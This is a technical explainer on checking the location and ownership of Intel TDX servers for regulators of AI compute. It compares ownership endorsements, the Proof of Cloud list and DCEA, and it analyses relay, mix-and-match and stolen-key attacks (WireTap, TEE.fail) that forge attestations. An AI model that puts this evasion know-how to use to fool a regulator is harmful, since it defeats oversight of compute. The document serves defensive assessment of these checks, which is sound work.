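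Web browsers deal with a similar problem by shipping with a list of accepted certificate authorities, which have to check that an applicant controls a domain name. Bronk and colleagues define no such hierarchy for endorsements, so every verifier has to decide which issuers to trust and get their root certificates separately. The format also doesn't limit which owners an issuer can name, so a verifier that trusts a small hosting company to endorse its own servers should reject any endorsement in which that company names a competitor as the owner.

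### How an issuer knows which servers to endorse

Before signing, an honest issuer must make sure the PIID belongs to one of its own machines. Otherwise an employee could slip the PIID of a server at home into the list.

In the white paper's solution, as Flashbots describes it, the provider records the permanent Processor Registration ID (PRID) of each processor it buys as the processor passes through its supply chain. When an assembled server boots for the first time and gets a PIID, an Intel-signed document called the Platform Composition Manifest links that PIID to the PRIDs of the server's processors. The provider endorses the server only if it has already recorded those PRIDs. If the server later gets a new PIID, the provider can repeat the check.

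The endorsement contains no PRIDs, so a verifier can't tell whether the issuer actually did this.

PRIDs could also help a regulator recognize a server after an SGX factory reset, because they stay the same and the composition manifests link them to the new PIID. However, the regulator could not get the PRIDs from quotes. According to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, Intel's tool extracts PIIDs from platform manifests, PCK certificates and quotes, but PRIDs only from platform manifests. The operator controls those manifests.

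### Why Intel uses the PIID

Intel first considered the PPID, the identifier that Google's registry uses. In 2024, a working group that included people from Google approved an Intel proposal based on the PPID. Intel later switched to the PIID, which has "cleaner revocation properties" according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by a member of the working group who is an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for technologies like SGX and TDX.

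This makes most sense for older single-package servers, where the PPID depends on a key inside the chip and survives a reset. An endorsement of such a PPID would follow the chip to its next owner. On a server with replaceable platform keys, a factory reset changes both identifiers, so the PIID's advantage is less clear. The PIID still has a practical benefit because an operator can read it from the platform manifest while setting up the server, whereas the PPID is available in plaintext only after Intel replies.

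Older single-package Intel servers, such as those with Xeon E3 processors, have no PIID, although the Ritual employee's essay says that every DCAP quote contains one. TDX servers should all have a PIID.

### Ending an endorsement early

Suppose server A's operator sells it in 2027, and its endorsement runs until 2031. The seller cannot cancel just that endorsement, because Bronk and colleagues define no revocation list for individual endorsements. Flashbots mentions that a provider could request revocation, as with PCK certificates, but the draft format does not support this.

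Bronk and colleagues instead recommend a factory reset when a server changes owners. The reset gives the server a new PIID, so the old endorsement no longer matches it and the new owner needs a new one.

This works only if someone performs the reset. Otherwise, the old endorsement still names the seller as the owner of the buyer's machine. A reset may also be reversible, because restoring a backup of the key blobs would presumably bring back both the old PIID and its endorsement.

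An issuer can also revoke a certificate in its own chain, which invalidates every endorsement that depends on it. Bronk and colleagues therefore suggest using a separate intermediate CA for each fleet, customer or batch. If 500 servers share an intermediate CA and one is stolen, the issuer can revoke that CA's certificate and then issue new endorsements for the other 499.

The issuer would need to sign the 499 replacements with a new key. If it kept its old signing key and only got a new certificate for it, the thief could attach that certificate to the stolen server's endorsement, which would work again.

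### A server that leaves the data center

Filip Rezabek and Jonathan Passerat-Palmbach of Flashbots raise the more basic objection that an endorsement is a snapshot of the provider's inventory and may be out of date by the time someone checks it. If a corrupt data center operator removes an endorsed server without resetting it, the server keeps its PIID and can still pass the check from an uncontrolled location until the endorsement expires or the provider acts.

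Under Intel's default, if someone moved a server one year after the issuer endorsed it, the endorsement would remain valid for another four years.

As a partial solution, Bronk and colleagues suggest keeping the validity window short and renewing endorsements at an event that already happens regularly, such as Intel's roughly twice-yearly TCB recoveries. A stolen server would then keep a valid endorsement for about six months at most. Renewal is not technically necessary, because the PIID stays the same when the operator installs patches.

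Signing 10,000 endorsements twice a year takes a computer very little time, but confirming that all 10,000 servers are still in place takes far more work. A program that automatically renewed every endorsement would also renew the one for a stolen server, and the short validity period would achieve nothing.

Short validity periods for endorsements work best when the issuer is honest and someone else moves the server. An operator that moves its own server can keep signing new endorsements for it, so a regulator inspecting that operator would need other evidence, as it would with Google's registry.

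### The risk of tracking

Bronk and colleagues warn that a PIID can be used to track a server across attestations. An endorsement adds the owner's name, which anyone who receives the file can read. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to consider whether this is acceptable before giving endorsements to people they do not trust.

Suppose a competitor uses several online services that send their users quotes with full certificate chains. It could already tell from the PIIDs when two services had run on the same machine. With the endorsements, it could also learn who owned that machine. If it collected enough endorsements, it would have a minimum count of the owner's servers.

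A factory reset limits the tracking but also breaks the link to a regulator's records. A registry that used PIIDs would therefore need a rule requiring operators to report every reset.

### Who issues endorsements today

No cloud provider appears to be issuing these endorsements publicly yet. When Flashbots described the scheme, it knew of no timetable for deployment.

The essay by the Ritual employee compares the three largest cloud providers and describes none of them as an issuer. Microsoft Azure has its own certificates showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure, and Amazon has a separate attestation system, Nitro, that it signs itself. The employee thought Google was best placed to adopt Intel's scheme because it uses Intel's standard attestation, but reported that Google was working on a link based on the PPID. That work appears to have led to the registry.

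Intel's software is also new. The first version of its POE Generator came out by May 2026. It could extract identifiers from a server's files, but Benny_Intel did not list signing among its functions. By the July draft, the tool could also build and sign endorsements, and Intel had published a second tool for checking them. Both are open source, so a small hosting company could start issuing endorsements without writing its own software.

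### A public authority as the issuer

Bronk and colleagues mention owners, cloud providers and fleet managers as possible issuers, but nothing in the format excludes a public authority or a licensed auditor. Nobody appears to have tried this, so we can only infer what it would change.

The main change would be that the regulator relied on an auditor's word instead of the operator's. An auditor could visit a data center, request a fresh quote from each server, compare the machines with the operator's purchase and lease records, and sign the endorsements itself. The operator could then no longer renew an endorsement for a server it had moved. Other governments could check the same endorsements offline if they trusted the auditor's root certificate. The authority could also publish a list of licensed auditors, which would supply the hierarchy that Intel's scheme lacks.

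A server can forward a request to another machine, so the auditor would also need a way to confirm that each quote came from the server being inspected.

An endorsement also has no field for location. To add one, an authority would have to publish its own version of the format. Or it could use a separate intermediate CA for each data center, so that the certificate chain showed which site the auditor had visited. Either way, the location would be correct only as of the visit. With a 90-day window, an operator could move a server the day after the visit and still present a valid endorsement for almost three months.

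## A shared list of vetted servers, and a second signature from the data center

A valid quote may come from a different machine than the one the verifier expects. Two projects try to solve this without relying on one cloud company's registry. The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of confidential-computing and blockchain companies, vets servers and keeps a signed list of their hardware identifiers. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) uses a second security chip to sign a statement about the server, which the verifier checks against the TDX quote.

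### How an operator can relay a quote

Suppose an operator runs server A in a data center and keeps server X, another genuine TDX machine, in a workshop. A regulator connects to X and sends it a random number. X forwards the number to A, A produces a quote, and X returns that quote to the regulator. Every signature is valid and the number is fresh, but the quote describes A.

An encrypted connection to the trust domain on A, set up with a key hash in REPORTDATA, would protect a customer's data from X. It wouldn't help a regulator identify the machine in front of them, because X can still present A's identity as its own.

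The operator could also have X produce its own quote, since a quote does not reveal the machine's location. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and three others therefore argued in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) that attestation should include evidence that the machine is in a trusted data center. They were concerned about physical attacks, which are much easier in a workshop than in a data center.

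### Who runs the shared list

Secret Labs, which develops the blockchain Secret Network, announced the alliance in its response to a physical attack that researchers published in October 2025. It described a consortium whose members would check where each other's servers came from and confirm that the servers were in data centers with controlled access. New hosting providers could join by having their hardware checked in the same way.

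iExec, another blockchain company, lists the members on its page *Proof of Cloud*. Besides iExec they are Secret Network, Phala Network, Automata, Primus, Nillion, zkP2P, Oasis, Flashbots, zkVerify and Aleph Cloud. Some of them sell services that run on the listed servers. Phala, for example, rents out protected virtual machines.

Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website*, the code repository for the alliance's site, contains a draft charter (version 0.1) and a form for companies that want to join. The repository lists only Secret Network and Phala as members, so it is probably out of date.

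### What a machine has to pass

The alliance defines three levels of vetting, which *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* summarizes:

| Level | What it requires | In use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People confirm that a provider controls the particular machine | Yes |
| 2 | The machine supplies cryptographic evidence, using DCEA's method | No |
| 3 | Someone monitors the machine continuously | No |

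For now, every listing depends on people to vet the server. zkVerify (2025), which checks mathematical proofs for blockchain applications, says that members use audits, facility visits and direct attestation. A visitor can see the building, while a remote attestation shows only that the machine exists somewhere.

The first official vetting session took place at Devconnect, a conference for developers building on the Ethereum blockchain. Phala's founders, Secret Network's chief executive and zkVerify took part. They attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, and planned to add a sixth within weeks. They prepared scripts in advance, sent random challenges, checked the TDX quotes live and compared hashes of their results.

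These steps would catch an old quote or a false result from one participant, but not a relay. zkVerify's account does not mention a witness at either data center. iExec describes the sessions as physical inspections that make sure machines are in professional facilities, so a regulator would need to know whether someone visited separately or the members relied on the hosting companies' records.

The members also describe the approval rule differently. zkVerify says several members check and sign each entry, and none can change the list alone. iExec says a group of independent members must all sign. Neither says how many members that takes. If two of the eleven companies were enough, two business partners could add each other's machines without anyone else checking them.

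The number of listed machines is also unclear. zkVerify wrote in December 2025 that anyone could inspect the registry, but the 2026 essay that describes the three levels reports finding no public way to search it, although the charter provides for an append-only log. The only published count is of the five machines from Devconnect, and members may have added others before or since.

### Checking a quote against the list

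The alliance publishes the code for a trust server, which compares quotes with the list. According to Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the page that documents it, the server works as follows for an Intel machine:

1. It receives a quote and checks the signatures with Intel's verification library.
2. It extracts the PPID.
3. It looks for the machine on a revocation list and refuses it if it is there.
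4. It looks for the machine on the list of approved machines.
5. If it finds the machine there, it returns a signed token, a short file that other programs can check.

For servers with AMD processors, it uses AMD's chip ID instead of a PPID.

The token contains a hash of the quote, the machine's identifier, a label, a timestamp and the main measurements. It has no separate field for the building or the country, so a regulator would have to rely on the label or get the location from the alliance. It also has no expiration date, which leaves each verifier to decide how old a token it will accept.

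A token means that the trust server saw a valid quote from an approved machine, not that the machine is running acceptable software. According to the documentation, verifiers should check the measurements themselves and compare REPORTDATA with the challenge they sent. A verifier who skips the REPORTDATA comparison could accept a token for somebody else's quote.

By default, one trust server signs the token alone. An optional mode combines partial signatures from several servers so that no single company can issue a token, but the documentation does not specify how many servers must take part. Token signatures are separate from the signatures on the list, so even if five companies approved a machine, a single server could still sign tokens for it every day afterward.

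A different program from the alliance relies even more on individual members. Proof of Cloud describes it as about 130 lines of code that look up hardware identifiers and send Intel quotes to Phala's cloud service for checking. If the server belongs to Phala, Phala is verifying its own machine. A verifier can avoid this by checking the quote with Intel's library and using the alliance only to look up the hardware identifier.

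### How a machine leaves the list

In December 2025, the Proof of Cloud trust server had only a list of approved machines. By May 2026 it also had a revocation list. If a machine appears on both lists, the server refuses it and returns the revocation time. The documentation does not explain who decides to revoke a machine or on what grounds.

A revocation also takes time to reach verifiers. The alliance builds the revocation list into the trust server's software, so a company running an old copy will keep approving a revoked machine until it installs a new one. Phala promises that Proof of Cloud lets anyone "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately", but the software does not support this. Nothing at Level 1 would detect that someone had moved a server, since continuous monitoring is part of Level 3.

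iExec compares an entry to a car's vehicle identification number. For newer Intel servers, that makes the entry sound more permanent than it is. An SGX factory reset drops a server from the list until members vet its new PPID, while an operator who replaces both processors one at a time keeps the listing.

### The machine in the garage

Users have objected to the list, mainly because outsiders cannot tell how a machine got onto it. They posted their objections in the trust server's code repository and in the discussion forum of dstack, the software that Phala's cloud runs on.

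One of these users wrote that in a video by Phala about the October 2025 attack, a participant was surprised to learn that the list included a machine in his own garage. He could have tampered with it without anyone noticing. According to the user, the machine was listed because whoever compiled the list considered its owner a reliable long-term provider.

This is a secondhand account, and the user did not identify the machine or say when it was listed. If it is accurate, somebody approved the machine based on its owner's reputation, without visiting it or asking for a data center's records. The alliance's signatures would not have helped, because members can sign an incorrect entry.

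Another objection is that hosting companies have a financial reason to cheat. Ordinary servers are cheaper and faster than protected ones, so a company could run a customer's software on an ordinary machine and claim it was on a listed one. A member's approval of its own partners' machines would then be worth little. Mutual checks help only if some of the checkers would lose business if a bad machine was approved, or at least have nothing to gain from it.

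The critics also asked how the alliance could know that nobody had tampered with a machine in the factory or during later repairs. The alliance has not published a method for checking this. A visitor can confirm that a server is in a locked room, but would have to open the server to look for added hardware, and someone could still tamper with it during a repair after the visit.

The dstack user overstated one criticism, that an attacker could present a genuine machine's PPID from a compromised machine. Copying the PPID alone would fail, because the trust server checks the signatures on the quote. The attacker would also need to steal the genuine machine's key or relay quotes from that machine.

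The user had raised the matter in the alliance's repository a week before posting on the dstack forum and had not received a reply. In the forum post, the user asked Phala whether it planned to adopt DCEA, which the user considered a better basis for trust than a list.

### What DCEA adds

Filip Rezabek, Jonathan Passerat-Palmbach and five colleagues published DCEA in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many servers already have. The TPM can use its own keys to sign a quote separate from Intel's.

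While a server starts, its software reports each component to the TPM before running it. The TPM stores the results in platform configuration registers (PCRs). It never overwrites a register with a value that software chooses. Instead it computes

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement),

so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. The RTMR registers in a trust domain work in a similar way.

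Each TPM also has an endorsement key. In DCEA, the company that runs the data center issues a certificate for this key, identifying the chip as part of its infrastructure. This certificate is DCEA's only evidence of the server's location. If the company certifies a TPM outside the data center, a verifier will wrongly conclude that the TPM's server is inside it.

DCEA covers two arrangements. In one, a cloud provider runs the host software and gives each customer's virtual machine a virtual TPM, a program that imitates a TPM chip. In the other, a customer rents a bare-metal server and installs the host software. The verifier may not trust this customer, so the bare-metal version must detect changes to the host software.

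### Binding the two quotes together

On a bare-metal server, the binding that Flashbots describes has four steps:

1. The server starts with Intel Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which measures the early startup code, the host operating system and the virtual TPM program into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The server creates a signing key for the virtual TPM and seals it to those two registers, which means that the key works only when they contain the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
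3. The trust domain puts a hash of that public key in its TDX report. Intel's quoting enclave then signs the report as usual.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number and receives a TDX quote and a TPM quote. It checks both certificate chains, the random number in each quote, and whether the hash in the TDX quote matches the key that signed the TPM quote.

In the version that the security proof uses, the trust domain puts this value in its report:

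*B* = SHA-384(*T* ‖ *n*),

where *T* is the virtual TPM's public key and *n* is the verifier's random number. *B* takes up 48 bytes, so it fits in the 64-byte REPORTDATA field. Intel's signature on the quote therefore covers the choice of TPM key, and nobody can substitute another key afterward.

The verifier also checks that the virtual TPM's PCRs 0 to 7 agree with the trust domain's RTMRs where both record the same startup components. This check would expose an operator who combined quotes from two machines with different software. But two machines with the same software produce the same values, so a match does not identify a server. DCEA relies on the TPM's certificate and the hardware identifier in the TDX quote for that.

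DCEA's checks on the host software are an advantage over the alliance's list and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. A dishonest tenant could run a modified hypervisor on a server that is in the right building and belongs to the right company. On a bare-metal server with DCEA, the modified hypervisor would change PCR 18, and the virtual TPM's key would stop working.

### Can an attacker still relay the TPM quote?

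The main concern in DCEA's design is a "mix-and-match" attack. The attacker runs the trust domain on server X in the workshop and rents server C from a cloud company. When the verifier requests both quotes, X produces the TDX quote and C produces the TPM quote. If the verifier accepts them as a pair, it will wrongly conclude that the trust domain is in the cloud.

Sealing prevents the attacker from copying C's key to X. Flashbots adds that the trust domain on X would refer to a different TPM key from the one on C, so the hashes would not match.

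This argument seems incomplete. The trust domain receives the TPM's public key through the host software, which the attacker controls on X. The attacker could give it C's public key from the start and forward each request to C, where the key still works. The hashes would then match, and so would the measurements if both machines ran the same software. The defense would depend on the approved software on C signing only for trust domains on C, and the attacker might get around that by running a small forwarding program in one of those trust domains.

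Flashbots also suggests a time limit, because relaying over a long distance adds delay. This would work best if TPMs always took the same time to answer, but in the designers' tests a hardware TPM took about half a second on average, and its times varied a good deal. A relay between two cities in the same country might add only 10 or 20 milliseconds, which would be hard to notice amid that variation.

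A data center could make the attack much harder by including the server's PPID in the TPM's certificate. The verifier would compare it with the PPID in the TDX quote and see that X and C were different machines. DCEA uses both identifiers but does not describe a record that connects them. A regulator that adopted the scheme should require such a record.

### What the security proof covers

The designers also defined an ideal machine that can truthfully attest to its own location, and argued mathematically that an ordinary TDX machine with DCEA is just as secure against an attacker who controls the host software. They used the universal composability framework, in which a result still holds when the protocol is part of a larger system.

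The published argument is a proof sketch. One step relies on a way of transforming signatures that is only a conjecture in the underlying model of attested hardware. Another step assumes that an attacker cannot obtain a valid TPM quote from a remote machine, because the key is sealed there. Sealing prevents the attacker from using a copy of the key, but it doesn't rule out the remote machine signing on the attacker's behalf.

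The proof also takes several things for granted:

- Intel and the TPM's manufacturer issue genuine keys.
- Nobody tampers with the processors, the TPM or the server.
- The data center company issues its certificates correctly.
- Someone clears the sensitive keys before a server leaves the building.

These assumptions are acceptable for a customer who trusts the cloud company but not the tenant running the host software. But a regulator inspecting the cloud company would be assuming most of what it wants to find out. The proof can't detect a company that certifies a TPM in the wrong country or moves a server without clearing its keys.

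### The prototype and its speed

The team built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only large provider they found that offered both TDX virtual machines with virtual TPMs and bare-metal TDX servers with access to the physical TPM. Microsoft Azure offered only the virtual machines. OVH had bare-metal TDX servers but provided TPMs only by special arrangement.

They ran each operation 500 times and measured the parts separately. The totals in the table are sums of their averages.

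| Part | Virtual machine | Bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| TDX quote | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparing measurements | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Total | 0.55 seconds | 1.85 seconds |

The team reported a total time of roughly 0.6 seconds, which is consistent with the virtual machine version. The stronger bare-metal version would take about three times as long, or somewhat less if the server produced both quotes at the same time.

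The bare-metal TDX time comes from a local machine rather than Google's servers, and the description of the TPM tests mentions both Google and an OVH site in Canada. The team estimated the comparison time from a similar task, checking a TPM's event log against its registers. These uncertainties matter little in practice, because two seconds per check is fast enough for an inspection. At 1.85 seconds each, a regulator could check 10,000 servers one after another in a little over five hours.

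The larger burden falls on the data center. It has to give customers access to the TPMs, support TXT and issue a certificate for every chip. Someone also has to maintain a list of approved host software and update it after every patch. Outsiders can judge that software only if its source code is public. Flashbots expects some providers to resist, because these features add work and may reveal details they prefer to keep private.

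Even Flashbots, whose staff helped design DCEA, uses Google's simpler registry lookup for its own services.

### Which one would help a regulator

| | Proof of Cloud list at Level 1 | DCEA on a bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| What a successful check shows | Members accepted a server with this PPID | A certified TPM vouches for the server, which started with approved host software |
| Who vouches for the location | The members who signed the entry | The company that certified the TPM |
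| Other parties the verifier trusts | Intel and whoever runs the trust server | Intel and the TPM's manufacturer |
| Main cost | People have to vet every machine | The data center has to change its systems |
| Cooperation needed | The server's operator and the members | The data center company and the server's operator |
| Progress by 2026 | At least five machines vetted | Prototype |

The list suits a data center whose owner will not sign anything, because outsiders need only the operating company's help to vet a machine. Vetting would be slow at a large site. If two people needed ten minutes per server, 10,000 servers would take them about 1,700 hours, and they would have to return whenever a factory reset changed a PPID. Once the data center had set it up, DCEA would take far less work per server, but it would rely on the data center to vouch for its own servers.

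A regulator could combine the two by visiting the site and certifying the TPMs itself. The DCEA paper suggests that a trusted authority could certify servers outside the cloud if the servers had tamper-evident cases and kept records of any intrusion. The regulator's certificate would replace the company's, and later checks could run remotely.

This still would not reveal that a server had moved. The TPM, the processors and their PPID would normally travel with the server, and all the keys would work in the new building. Flashbots' objection that endorsements are only a snapshot applies here too. The regulator would need someone to report the move, a tamper-evident case that recorded it, or another visit.

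## When a server's key is stolen

Every check so far assumes that only server A can sign with server A's PCK. In the fall of 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server extract its keys.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 30, 2025 | October 28, 2025 |
| Servers affected | 3rd Gen Xeon with DDR4 memory | 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6, with DDR5 memory |
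| Intel technology broken | SGX | SGX and TDX |
| Key extracted | Attestation key | PCK |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time needed | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They took the PCK from a server with UpToDate status, Intel's best rating. That rating depends on patches, and they report that Intel has indicated that no microcode update can fix the memory encryption in current processors. A server whose key has been stolen can therefore remain UpToDate.

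After WireTap, the researchers used a stolen key to forge an attestation, joined the test network of the blockchain Secret Network, and received the network's secret seed, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

### What a thief can sign

A stolen attestation key works only with a QE report that certifies it. With a stolen PCK, the thief can write a new QE report that certifies a new attestation key, then sign quotes with that key. The thief can then choose almost everything in the quote, including the measurements, the QE-ID and the TDX module version. The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification as UpToDate.

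The thief cannot change the PCK certificate, because Intel signed it. A quote forged with A's key therefore still carries A's PPID, PIID and patch level. But the quote no longer shows that A produced it, because the thief can forge it on any computer, even one without SGX or TDX, while A is switched off. Researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) said WireTap lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

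A thief who steals one PCK can impersonate only one server. An operator that wanted to impersonate 50 listed servers would have to extract 50 keys. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 13 hours, not counting preparation.

### One listed server and three unlisted ones

Suppose a regulator allows an operator to run a certain AI model only on listed servers, and every machine must send a quote before loading the model. One of the operator's servers, A, is listed. The operator extracts A's PCK and copies it to three unlisted machines, W, X and Y.

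The regulator sends all four machines different random numbers and gets back four valid quotes, each with the PPID that begins with 7A3E. If the regulator checks only that the PPID is on its list, it will approve all four machines.

A more careful regulator could look for the following signs:

| Sign | How much it reveals |
|---|---|
| The same PPID in several quotes at once | Little by itself, because one server can run several trust domains |
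| More trust domains under one PPID than A has memory for | Strong evidence, if the regulator knows A's hardware |
| Different QE-IDs or TDX module versions under one PPID within the same minute | Strong evidence, but the operator can avoid it by copying A's values into every forged quote |
| Replies from different networks | Weak evidence, because the operator can send all its traffic through one building |
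| A quote from A while a witness sees that A is off | Almost conclusive, and it rules out a relay, which needs A to be running |

The regulator would probably not notice a one-for-one substitution. If the operator sold A and had a laptop answer for it every month, the regulator would still receive one quote per month under A's PPID. Two regulators in different countries could also each receive one plausible quote and never learn about the other's.

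Checking the graphics processors as well might not help. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a different computer, while their own machine ran the workload without protection.

A forged quote also inherits whatever a registry or endorsement says about A, because those schemes identify the server by its PPID or PIID.

### Revoking the certificate

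Once Intel adds A's certificate to its revocation list, any verifier with a current copy will reject the quotes from W, X and Y. It will also reject A's real quotes made with the same key.

Intel can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft. It learned easily in the case of TEE.fail, because the researchers had published a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to get a copy issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, which was 12 days after the researchers went public. A verifier that had downloaded the old list on November 8 and kept it for 30 days could have accepted the bot's attestations until December 8. Intel also warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an old list and would keep accepting the fake attestations.

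Intel asks anyone who suspects a key is being misused to contact its product security team. It does not say how much evidence it needs or how quickly it will act. If nobody reports the theft, the certificate can remain valid for the rest of its roughly seven-year life.

Intel responds differently when a leak might affect a whole model. In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies reported extracting a key from a Gemini Lake chip, a low-cost processor for small computers, and said that the key decrypts the SGX keys of individual devices. Intel (2026) said that it would update its attestation data for the affected platform and that TDX was not affected. If Intel used the same approach for TEE.fail, it would have to downgrade every TDX server of the affected generations, including those that nobody had attacked.

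### What a TCB recovery changes

A TCB recovery that includes new microcode gives server A a new PCK, which the thief cannot calculate from the old one. The thief can still sign with the old PCK, but only under a certificate for the old patch level.

Verifiers that use Intel's early data will soon rate the forged quotes OutOfDate, but verifiers that use the standard data may take another 12 months. A registry that counts out-of-date servers as present would still accept the forged quotes after that, unless it enforced a deadline for updates.

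Some recoveries don't stop a thief from using a stolen key. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists new microcode in the BIOS as the fix for 4th and 5th Gen Xeon servers in August 2025, but only a new TDX module in February 2026. The module's version appears in the trust domain report, which a thief with the PCK can write. Someone who took a key from a fully patched server in October 2025 could therefore claim to have the February module, and the quote should still pass as UpToDate.

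Intel's list has no entry for WireTap or TEE.fail. A recovery can replace a stolen key, but anyone who gets to the server again could steal the new one just as easily.

### What a factory reset repairs

An SGX factory reset replaces the stolen key, so there is no need to wait for new microcode. After a new registration, server A has a new PPID and a new PCK that the thief does not know.

As far as Intel's description shows, the reset does not invalidate the old certificate. W, X and Y could keep answering under the old PPID until Intel revoked the certificate or the regulator removed that PPID from its list. The operator therefore has to report both the reset and the theft, but an operator that stole its own key has no reason to do so.

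A reset also leaves each processor's hardware key unchanged, so a thief who had that key might be able to decrypt the new platform keys too. The researchers did not report extracting one. On older single-package servers, where the PCK comes directly from a key in the chip, a reset would not replace the PCK.

A server can probably register again after Intel revokes its PCK certificate. The Registration Service rejects processors whose registration certificates Intel has revoked, but Intel's notice about TEE.fail mentions only the revocation list for PCK certificates.

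*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* presents the reset as a way for servers with Platform Ownership Endorsements to recover from TEE.fail, because forged quotes with the old PIID fail verification against current endorsements. This works only if the verifier requires a current endorsement. Otherwise, the thief can present the old endorsement with the forged quotes until that endorsement expires.

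### The question about second-hand processors

In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's public forum, Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports for an owner whose PCK is stolen, what steps they involve, how long they take, and when verifiers would start rejecting the stolen key. Elod also pointed out that someone could extract a key months or years before the buyer installs the processor, then use it later. Nobody had replied by November 29, 2025.

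According to Intel's documentation for Xeon Scalable processors, if a buyer installs a used processor in a new server and the server creates new platform keys, a PCK stolen from the processor's previous server will not match the new PCK. But a buyer who gets a complete used server with its flash memory intact also gets its old platform keys, and should reset the server before relying on it.

The reset protects the buyer's new identity, but the seller could still use the old one. A regulator that listed the server under its previous PPID would need to remove that entry when the server was sold.

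A buyer cannot confirm from Intel's documentation, or by inspecting a used processor, that nobody has stolen its hardware key. No published attack on these servers has obtained this key, but a buyer worried about better-equipped thieves would have to buy new processors and track them from the factory.

### Why Intel considers these attacks out of scope

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the attack extends to DDR5 servers but maintains Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had said the same about WireTap a month earlier. According to *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM*, a summary by the security firm Hacken, Intel placed such attacks "outside the boundary of protection" of its memory encryption. Intel did not plan to give them a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus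 Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on AMD's competing technology and says AMD plans no fix.

This is narrower than the threat model that Cheng and colleagues described for TDX, in which the attacker may have physical access. A customer who relied on that description could expect more protection than Intel now says it offers.

Intel's technical reasons go back to the move from personal computers to servers. In the original SGX, the processor checked whether anyone had changed enclave memory or restored old contents. Johnson and colleagues explain that these checks took up memory and slowed programs down, because the processor had to fetch extra data each time. Customers wanted to put whole applications in enclaves, which would have increased this overhead. According to Chuang and colleagues, protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

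Johnson and colleagues therefore removed the checks and used simpler encryption. Their comparison of the two designs shows that the server version does not protect memory against physical tampering or replay, and that its secrecy guarantee covers only certain kinds of physical attack. Intel first published this in 2021, more than four years before WireTap.

After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) published a technical paper on its memory protections. One optional protection adds a checksum to each small block of memory so the processor can detect changes. It stores the checksums in space normally used to help correct memory errors, which makes the memory less reliable. According to Intel's *Hardware Setup*, servers need particular memory modules to use this option with TDX. The option would not by itself stop TEE.fail, which Intel describes as reading memory without altering it.

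Intel did not promise new hardware in its announcement about TEE.fail. Writing for Intel in May, Bryant (2026) said in *Breaking the Root of Trust* that outside researchers had found no successful attacks on the basic security guarantees of the company's latest platforms. Bryant does not mention TEE.fail, although Intel had already listed Xeon 6 among the affected processors. The statement is defensible only if those guarantees do not cover physical attacks, so a regulator should not take it to mean that the keys are safe from an operator.

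### Admitting only known machines

The WireTap researchers advised networks not to trust a machine just because it had a valid quote, and to require further permission. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could admit only specific processors known to be in physically secure places.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response either already controlled who could join or began to do so. According to Hacken, Secret Network stopped admitting new machines, limited participation to an approved list and replaced its secret seeds. Phala responded to WireTap by replacing SGX with TDX and NVIDIA's technology, but TEE.fail then broke TDX as well.

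For a cloud customer, this advice is compatible with Intel's position, which leaves physical protection to the data center. The customer chooses a data center with guards, cameras and locked rooms, where an outsider would struggle to get 15 minutes alone with a server.

A regulator inspecting the operator has a harder problem, because the guards work for the company that might want to extract the keys. An approved list would help only if someone independent controlled access to the servers. Elod asked whether an owner could combine Intel's recovery procedures with a physical audit and a locked enclosure. Intel's description of the reset suggests this could work if the steps happen in the right order.

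An inspector would examine server A and seal its case, then watch the operator reset the SGX keys from outside the case. The operator would register the server again. The regulator would then replace the old PPID on its list with the new one and ask Intel to revoke the old certificate. If the operator had extracted A's previous PCK, that key would no longer match a listed server. The regulator could rely on the new PPID as long as the seal remained intact, but any repair that opened the case would require another visit and another reset.

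## An inspector checks the servers in one AI data center

Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 AI servers at one data center, and a regulator wants to check the declaration. The site, visits and results are invented, but the server is a real product. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists eight GPUs and two Intel Xeon 6776P processors in each machine, so the site should have 80,000 GPUs. The servers are in 2,500 racks, with four in each. The operator has registered them all with Intel and given the regulator a list of each server's PPID, PCK certificate, rack and chassis serial number.

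An inspector visits in March and again in September to compare the servers' PPIDs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests a similar procedure in which inspectors catalog chips' unique identifiers and compare them with a declared inventory.

### The visit in March

After walking through the halls and counting the racks, the inspector uses a laptop to pick 300 racks at random and one server in each. At every chosen server, the check goes as follows:

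1. The operator moves any work off the server and starts a small trust domain on it.
2. The inspector unplugs all the network cables and connects the laptop directly.
3. The laptop sends a new random number, and the server returns a quote containing it.
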